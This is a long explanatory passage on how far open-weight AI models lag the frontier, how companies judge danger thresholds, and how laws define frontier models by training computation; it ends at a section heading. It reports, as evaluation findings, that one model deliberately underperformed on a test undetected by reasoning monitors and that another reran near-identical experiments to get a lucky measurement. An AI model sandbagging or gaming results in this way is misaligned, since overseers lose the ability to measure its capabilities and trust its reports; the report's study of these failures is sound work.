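The frontier moves in steps, so dividing a score gap by an average rate of progress can give the wrong lag. Suppose a company had released a model in March 2024 that was exactly as good as GPT-4, just after Claude 3 Opus set a new record. The gap would have been 0.3 points, or about two weeks at that period's rate of 8 points a year. The true lag would have been almost a year, because GPT-4 had reached that level the previous March.

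When the frontier jumps, converting a score gap into months overstates how far other models lag. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026. In a table published by Epoch AI, it scores 151.6, a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The best public model that day was 6.1 points ahead, which converts to 5.3 months, so the converted lag agreed with the actual one. Three days later, the release of GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap to 7.8 points, or 6.6 months, although the actual lag had grown by only three days. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by 5 points, which immediately added more than four months to every follower's converted lag.

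The estimated lag also depends on how models are matched. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the best open-weight models since January an average of four months and 8 points behind. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier in Epoch AI's table rose by 5.2 points between 11 December and 23 April, almost exactly 14 a year, so a burst of progress doesn't explain the difference. Edwards and Emberson compare the 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure is probably shorter because of how they paired open models with closed ones, or how they averaged. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three months and 7 points has the same mismatch.

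Errors in the scores also cause errors in the estimated lag. Kimi K2.6's score has a 90% interval of 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, it would have been more than eight months behind the frontier, and at the high end, ahead of every public model. The real uncertainty in the lag is narrower, since the models' errors are partly shared, but a lag stated to the day still implies too much precision.

### Three months or seven?

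In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured lags directly rather than converting point gaps into time. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a public closed model had matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

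A model's lag on a single index depends on the date when it is measured. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, as Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model was 52 days behind the frontier that day, 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later only because time had passed. Willison also gives the model's score on a different Artificial Analysis measure, the Intelligence Index, where it beat Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5.

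In cybersecurity the lag looks longer. GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, another Chinese company, was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber version of the ECI in October. It scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka's three-month estimate covers a different subject and uses a different index and a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released after Barry's comparison. That model has since narrowed the gap in cybersecurity. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that it matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks, which makes the lag four to five months.

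The effect of the test is easier to see when the model stays the same. Several groups measured GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026:

| Measure | Closed model at about the same level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
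| AISI, long cyberattacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The first row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and the two AISI rows come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI's short tasks test single skills, such as finding a flaw in a program, and each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The long test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI considers the long test weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

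### The American government's measurements

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of the US government that tests Chinese models against American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) places models on a common scale estimated from many tests, on which 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. It then looks for the American model at the same level. The individual scores show why the choice of tests matters so much:

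| Test (% score) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025, mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench, software (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF Archive, cyber | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench, cyber | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

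GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, a test with secret questions in which a model rewrites a program in another language. The first two rows alone would give the impression that it had caught up. CAISI found it well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had described it as roughly between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding.

Lags may look shorter on public tests because developers train for them or because the questions have leaked into the training data. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 scored only about half as much as the two public American models on ExploitBench, which is a public test. The mathematics test shows no gap mainly because every model is close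 to full marks. Private tests may show longer lags partly because they are harder.

Some published gaps are hard to convert into months. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. Dividing that 44-point gap by the ECI's yearly rise wouldn't give a lag in years, because the two are measured in different units. Calculating the lag would require knowing when an American model first scored 32.2% on the same tests. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release.

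The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier also differs from the lag between countries. The United States has the strongest closed models, but its best open-weight model is about three months behind China's by Raschka's measure. A model half a year behind the frontier can still do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

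### The lead of unreleased models

All these lags are measured against models that were public or at least announced. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a few cases indicate how much earlier.

One clue is the time between a model's announcement and its release. Epoch AI's table gives 20 December 2024 as the publication date for OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as its release date, nearly four months later. Another comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. The public got a model of that class, Fable 5, about nine weeks later. If companies typically hold models for two to four months, and the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the internal frontier is

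$$14\times\tfrac{2}{12}\approx 2.3\quad\text{to}\quad 14\times\tfrac{4}{12}\approx 4.7$$

points ahead of the public one. Kimi K3.1 Pro would then be five to seven months behind the best internal models instead of three.

That range rests on only two cases, and companies choose which models to announce early. It also counts time only from the announcement, when the company may already have been using the model internally for weeks. Most models in Epoch AI's table were announced and released on the same date, so how long their companies held them before release is unknown rather than zero. A better estimate would require companies to disclose when each model first reached its published scores.

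CAISI tested Mythos Preview, a restricted model, alongside two public American models. It switched off the outer safeguards on all three to measure their full ability. Mythos Preview scored 16.5 points higher than the better public model on ExploitBench and 2 points higher on PortBench, but 5 points lower than GPT-5.5 on CTF Archive. Its lead was large in one kind of work and absent in another, which a single figure in months would not show.

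### Studies of older models

Academic research also lags behind the frontier. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited studies that test language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They searched a database of papers from 2022 to early 2026, and an AI model screened the 112,303 results and selected 18,574. For the 12,668 studies with usable scores, they compared the best model in each study with the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

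The median study was 10.45 ECI points behind, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. Among the 746 studies that stated their test date and had usable scores, the median was only 3.52 points. At 14 points a year, these gaps convert to

$$\frac{10.45}{14}\times 12\approx 9\text{ months}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{3.52}{14}\times 12\approx 3\text{ months}$$

The larger figure depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. When a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay, the median gap would be 14.84 points. Assuming a year's delay, it would be 3.83, close to the figure for papers with known dates. Long delays before publication could therefore explain much of the difference between the two medians. Researchers who report their test dates may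 also be more careful and choose better models. The papers that gave dates are not a random sample, since 28% of the medical papers gave one but only 5% of the programming papers did.

The conversion from points to months also depends on a study's date. The frontier rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024, so a gap of 10.45 points would mean almost 16 months for an early study. Some studies also used a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was already on sale. Newer models alone would not close that gap, because it comes from the researchers' choice of model. The size of the gap is also uncertain because some papers said only "ChatGPT" without giving a version. The audit assumed that these papers used an old GPT-3.5 model, and a rule that took account of the date lowered the median gap to 9.01 points.

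The gap in points can grow even if researchers aren't getting slower. A constant lag of nine months equalled 6 points when the frontier rose by 8 a year, and equals 10.5 now that it rises by 14. This explains only some of the growth, because the gap widened by 4 points a year, or 12 in three years. Researchers do keep using old models. GPT-4o, from 2024, was still the most common main model in papers published in early 2026, followed by GPT-4.

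### Claims that "AI cannot do X"

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. Few readers could correct for this. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% of the full texts and 2% of the abstracts stated whether the mode was on.

A task that a 2024 model could do is probably still possible, but a failure shows only what that model couldn't do with those settings on that date. Suppose a study tests a model 10.45 points behind the frontier, is published six months later and is read a year after that. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, it will by then be $10.45+7+14\approx 31$ points above the tested model, which is more than the distance from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2.

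The newer model might still fail. On a test with a steepness of 0.1, like the invented one above, a gain of 10.45 points would raise a score of 30% to about 55%, but a score of 2% only to about 5%. Progress on a particular task may also be slower than on the index, as it has been for some visual tasks. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, and they warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They also found no clear sign that studies with negative conclusions had used weaker models than studies with positive ones, so readers can't dismiss the negative results just by blaming old models.

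A careful version of the claim is that GPT-4o, tested in March 2025 without tools, failed at X. Anyone who wants to know whether AI can do X today has to rerun the test on a current model, which is much easier if the original paper published its questions, prompts and settings.

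## How AI companies decide that a model has crossed a danger threshold

AI companies also have to make claims about what their newest models cannot do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Many have policies that set out how they will test for such abilities and what they will do if a model has them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

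An AI company starts with a threat, such as criminals using a model to break into a power company's network. It then describes the ability that would make this threat much worse, and that description is the threshold. Testing the ability directly would mean attacking a real power company, so testers use proxies, such as finding flaws in a copy of a widely used program. Experts consider what the results imply about the real ability, and a senior person decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes this decision.

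If the model has crossed the threshold, the company has to add safeguards, usually by protecting the model's weights from theft and limiting what users can get it to do. Nine of the policies also include conditions for holding back a release, and eight include conditions for stopping development. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores to assess a model, while most of the other companies leave more to judgement.

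### The thresholds of three companies

This table paraphrases the thresholds for the three most common threats. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from their policies in force in December 2025, and Anthropic's come from its 2026 policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. CB-2: helps expert teams to make new ones far worse than COVID-19 (reworded in May 2026) | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
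| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale. Critical: attacks many well-protected systems without human help | None among its four main threat models | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | High: is worth a good mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: fully automates the research, or cuts the time for a new generation of models to a fifth | Replaces all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | Speeds up AI progress substantially, or fully automates the work of any AI team at Google |

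OpenAI measures how much more a model helps than the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic compares it with the tools available in 2023. Fixing a date matters because each new model adds only a little to the one before it, so a company that used last year's model as its baseline might never find a large increase.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and while it is still developing a model at the Critical level.

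The gap in Anthropic's column has already had practical consequences. In April 2026 the company kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, largely because of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. A company can therefore consider a model too dangerous to release even if it has crossed none of the thresholds that would forbid its release.

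### What a failed test proves

An easy test can rule out danger. If building a certain weapon requires understanding a particular textbook, a model that fails an exam on the textbook can't help much with the weapon. Passing the exam doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because it may still lack the many other abilities the work requires.

Probabilities make the asymmetry clearer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the exam 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is dangerous after a pass is

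$$\frac{0.95\times 0.10}{0.95\times 0.10+h\times 0.90}$$

where $h$ is the share of harmless models that also pass. The corresponding calculation for a fail replaces 0.95 with 0.05 and $h$ with $1-h$.

| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% | 35% |
| 90% | 5% | 10.5% |

A fail is very reassuring while few harmless models can pass the test. Once nearly all harmless models pass, a pass barely changes the tester's estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous, leaving it at 10.5%.

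In 2026, Anthropic concluded that its automated AI research tasks no longer provided evidence that one of its models, Mythos Preview, was below the danger threshold. The company had used these tasks to show that its models lacked skills they would probably need to speed up AI research. One task was to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic considered a 300-fold speed-up equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up. Anthropic did not conclude that the model was above the threshold, because the tasks have clear goals and automatic scores, while much of a researcher's job is deciding what to try.

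A model's failure on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could normally process at once. It reran the affected tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the corrected scores did not change its earlier conclusions.

### The zone of ambiguity

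Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of ability, stricter safeguards would apply. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because these levels proved much more ambiguous than it expected.

Anthropic (2026) used the term "zone of ambiguity" for cases where it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, and gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

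Later results for Mythos Preview illustrate the problem. More than a dozen experts rated the model's help with planning a catastrophic attack on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which Anthropic had said would be a meaningful sign of the lower biological threshold, CB-1. In a separate trial, biologists with PhDs used the model to write a laboratory plan for a difficult but published procedure. Their plans contained an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, and Anthropic would have considered the result notable only if the average had been below 1.8. Only the first result suggested that the model had reached CB-1. Anthropic said that it was hard to be confident but applied the safeguards anyway.

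The same experts gave a clearer answer about CB-2, the higher threshold. Ratings of 4 from a third of them were needed to suggest that the model had plausibly reached it, and none of them gave a 4.

Applying safeguards in doubtful cases protects the public about as well as a firm finding would, but it does much less to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would convince governments and other companies of the need to act, and it admits that its own uncertainty made a weak case for that. Its other two reasons for the rewrite were slow government action and the difficulty of building the strictest safeguards alone, both of which would remain even if the tests were perfect.

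Some of the ambiguity comes from the companies' own choices. By September 2026 Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Graders estimated that the participants' submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what number would have changed it. Companies can state beforehand what result would change their decision, though some uncertainty about what a test means will remain.

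### Astra, from August to September

OpenAI went from doubt to a firm finding about GPT-6 Astra in less than a month. A model can meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks in either of two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

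On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached this level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, moved testing into isolated environments and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. OpenAI thus acted on the possibility of danger without waiting for proof, and then looked for better evidence.

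Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The best score in CAISI's comparison of Chinese and American models had been 57.2%. However, OpenAI worried that answers to the test had got into the training data. The threshold also concerns unknown flaws, which the test doesn't cover.

OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all of which had become public between June and August. The model Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and it combined new flaws into complete break-ins on both. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

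The previously unknown flaws are the strongest part of this evidence, because the model can't have memorised them. OpenAI's threshold requires "many" critical systems, but the published examples cover only one browser engine, one browser and one operating system. The experts judged, without measuring it, that the results would extend to many systems. That seems reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended programs in wide use.

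OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the finding. It could do so because it had begun preparing safeguards while it was still unsure. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to add a programme for defenders later. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses filters and monitors in addition to the model's own refusals.

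OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, also reports that when Astra was told to do badly on a test without getting caught, it could do so, and the monitors that read its reasoning did not notice. Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than its predecessor. But future threshold decisions will depend on models trying their best in tests, and this result shows that monitoring a model's reasoning can fail to detect when it isn't.

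### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to test directly than a model's ability to attack a browser, because it concerns the speed of a whole company. Anthropic intends it as an early sign of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In the version that applied to Mythos Preview, a model crossed the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

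Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be with no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about four times. The company still estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and a more productive researcher doesn't get more of it. It thought doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it saw.

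Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. This was mainly because, in daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one case, it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. One of 18 employees surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. The trend in Anthropic's models' capabilities had bent upwards by then, but the company attributed this to human research after interviews. Some early reports that the model had made major discoveries also turned out to describe smaller contributions.

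A blog post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research challenged this reasoning. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a rough model of the link between faster staff and faster progress:

$$\text{pace}=\frac{2}{3}L^{\,x}+\frac{1}{3}$$

Here $L$ is how many times faster the staff work, and a pace of 1 is the normal one. About two thirds of AI progress comes from better methods, which faster staff can speed up. The other third comes from larger training runs, which they can't. The exponent $x$ is below 1 because the amount of computing for experiments stays the same. Redwood Research's best guess for $x$ is 0.55, and it finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The results are very different:

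| Exponent | Pace if staff work 4 times as fast | Staff speed-up that would double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The same survey answer could mean that the threshold is far off or has already been crossed, depending on the exponent. Anthropic said that reaching the threshold would take ten times the gain, or about 40-fold in all. This implies an exponent of about 0.25, just below the range that Redwood Research finds plausible. Anthropic did not publish the calculation behind its statement.

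Redwood Research did not believe the fourfold figure either. Taken literally, it would mean that AI helps as much as if everyone did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Its own guess was 1.55, which gives a pace of about 1.2. People may report a larger number because the tasks they now do would take four times as long without AI, even though they would have chosen different tasks without it. Redwood Research's objection is therefore mainly that Anthropic's published evidence couldn't support an answer, rather than that its answer was wrong. It wanted the company to publish the survey question, say how seriously its leaders took the result, and ideally let an outsider run the survey.

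### A threshold that changed twice in six months

While this argument went on, Anthropic changed the wording of the threshold. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean progress in AI's abilities or in researchers' productivity. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the April version specified AI's abilities. Doubling researchers' productivity would therefore not be enough on its own for a company to cross the threshold.

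Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the version of Anthropic's threshold that took effect in July. The threshold is crossed only if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution caused the speedup, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

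Anthropic's next full assessment, published in August, still rated the risk as "low", but less confidently. According to *Reading It For The Cybers*, a commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this was partly because Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

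The public and private versions of the assessment also differed in tone. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic thought it plausible that the speed-up was already more than twofold, although it considered its central estimate more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish that result from 2, even though 1.97 sounds as if it falls short of the threshold.

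*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a study, published by METR in November, of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it.

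The rewording can change whether a rise in pace counts as a doubling. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. In April, Anthropic wanted to count only the part of the rise that AI had caused, so this rise would fall short of a doubling. According to Cotra's paraphrase of the July version, the whole rise counts as long as AI is a plausible cause, so a pace of 2 would be enough.

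Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, it again determined that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not triggered it. Mowshowitz objected strongly to this decision.

METR's range is too wide to establish that the pace has doubled. But the July wording covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, so proof isn't required. A company can't easily treat such a threshold as distant after telling investors that it may imminently meet it.

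### Margins, outsiders and longer arguments

One remedy is to act before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's early policy had a safety margin for this, meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale between tests. In 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and that nobody could yet predict models' abilities well enough to establish it with confidence.

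A sensible margin depends on how fast models improve and how long safeguards take to build. If a company needs three months to build safeguards and its models improve by 14 ECI points a year, it needs a margin of 3.5 points to cover the delay. If its measurements can be wrong by 3 points, the margin grows to 6.5. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by 5 points, so a single release could use up most of that margin. The example is too simple, because nobody knows where on the index a danger threshold lies. In practice, a company has to use an easier version of the dangerous task as its alarm.

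A margin matters most for AI research, where the risk begins when a company's own staff start using the model. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February 2026 and published its determination on 7 April, so any speed-up in research could have begun six weeks before publication. Earlier alarms can also disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that its extra checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop such work, including that of people defending computer systems.

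Another proposal is to have outsiders check the decision, which has already exposed weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the AI research section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR found that the company's conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of the automated tests had become too easy. One of the employees had never directly answered an important question.

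An outside reviewer's independence depends on the terms of the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their October review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In the November study, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic,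 has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

Companies can also make a full argument about a model's risk instead of asking only whether it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic now publishes risk reports that cover a model's abilities, how people could misuse them, the safeguards, and how likely those safeguards are to fail. The misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight numbered claims, from "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" to the claim that the list of threats is itself adequate. A critic can dispute one claim and see what else depends on it, which is difficult with an overall rating.

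Such a report can also reveal dangers that a capability test would miss. In August Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The company had to revise its assessment of the risk, even though its models had not become more capable.

One drawback is length, since the August report runs to 186 pages. Another is discretion, since a company that weighs everything together can more easily explain away an inconvenient result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives a reason to keep thresholds as well. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for AI research. A company guided by the threshold would already be preparing stronger safeguards,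 even though the overall risk alone would give it no reason to act yet.

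## How laws define a frontier model

A company can apply its own capability thresholds only once it has a model to test, and the results may stay ambiguous for months. A law has to make clear earlier than that whether a developer has duties. Otherwise some companies will break it by accident, and others will pay to meet requirements that don't apply to them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires officials who propose changes to its definitions to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can check the answer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

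Training computation does fairly well on all three counts. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that it is a single number developers can estimate before a training run, and that capability tends to rise with it. Large runs also need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which governments can track. Caputo adds that only rich companies can afford such runs, so regulation falls on those best able to bear it.

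### Counting the operations

An operation is one addition or multiplication. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares the total to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. For most language models, a good approximation is

$$F \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

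Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, roughly the amount that Caputo gives for leading models in early 2025:

$$6\times(4\times10^{11})\times(1.5\times10^{13})=3.6\times10^{25}$$

This model is above the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations and below the American threshold of $10^{26}$. If its developer then uses another $7\times10^{25}$ operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, the total rises to $1.06\times10^{26}$ and exceeds the American threshold too.

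An outsider who knows the hardware can reach the same figure another way. If 20,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second, run for 60 days at 35% of full speed, they perform about $3.6\times10^{25}$ operations. The developer knows all these numbers when it plans the run, but outsiders often don't. Costa's audit found no public computation estimate for any of the closed 2026 systems it covered.

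### The definitions in December 2026

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In committee |
| Line | Above $10^{25}$, the Act presumes systemic risk | Above $10^{26}$ | Above $10^{26}$ | Above $10^{26}$ |
| What counts | Cumulative training computation | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | As in California | Almost as in California |
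| Company size | Not part of the presumption | More duties above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | More duties at two higher levels of revenue and AI spending |
| Who can move the line | The European Commission | The legislature | Probably only the legislature | A Commerce Department official, but only upwards |

In Europe, exceeding the $10^{25}$ threshold is enough to bring a model into the category, but the Commission can also designate a model below it, taking into account factors such as its benchmark results, training data and number of users. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because a regulator with limited staff needs some cutoff for deciding which models to examine.

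In the American laws, the numerical threshold alone determines whether a general-purpose model is a frontier model. Any company that trains a model above it has basic duties, such as publishing a short report when it releases the model and reporting serious safety incidents. California's revenue test determines which companies must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The amended RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, uses the same figures. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 with definitions very similar to those in the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, so only California's is in force in December 2026.

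No federal bill has advanced far. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that six representatives from both parties sponsored the bill and that it went to two House committees on 23 July, with no further action by 9 September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes. If passed, it would block state laws of this kind, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

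The FRONTIER Act's size tests partly address a complaint about an earlier federal draft, which set a revenue minimum even for basic duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the new bill, follows an earlier post in which the same writer objected that a laboratory with plenty of capital and no sales could train frontier models without having any duties under the draft. The FRONTIER Act has no minimum for basic duties. But only a "large" developer must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and a developer counts as large only if it has both at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still be exempt from both requirements.

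### Who may change the number

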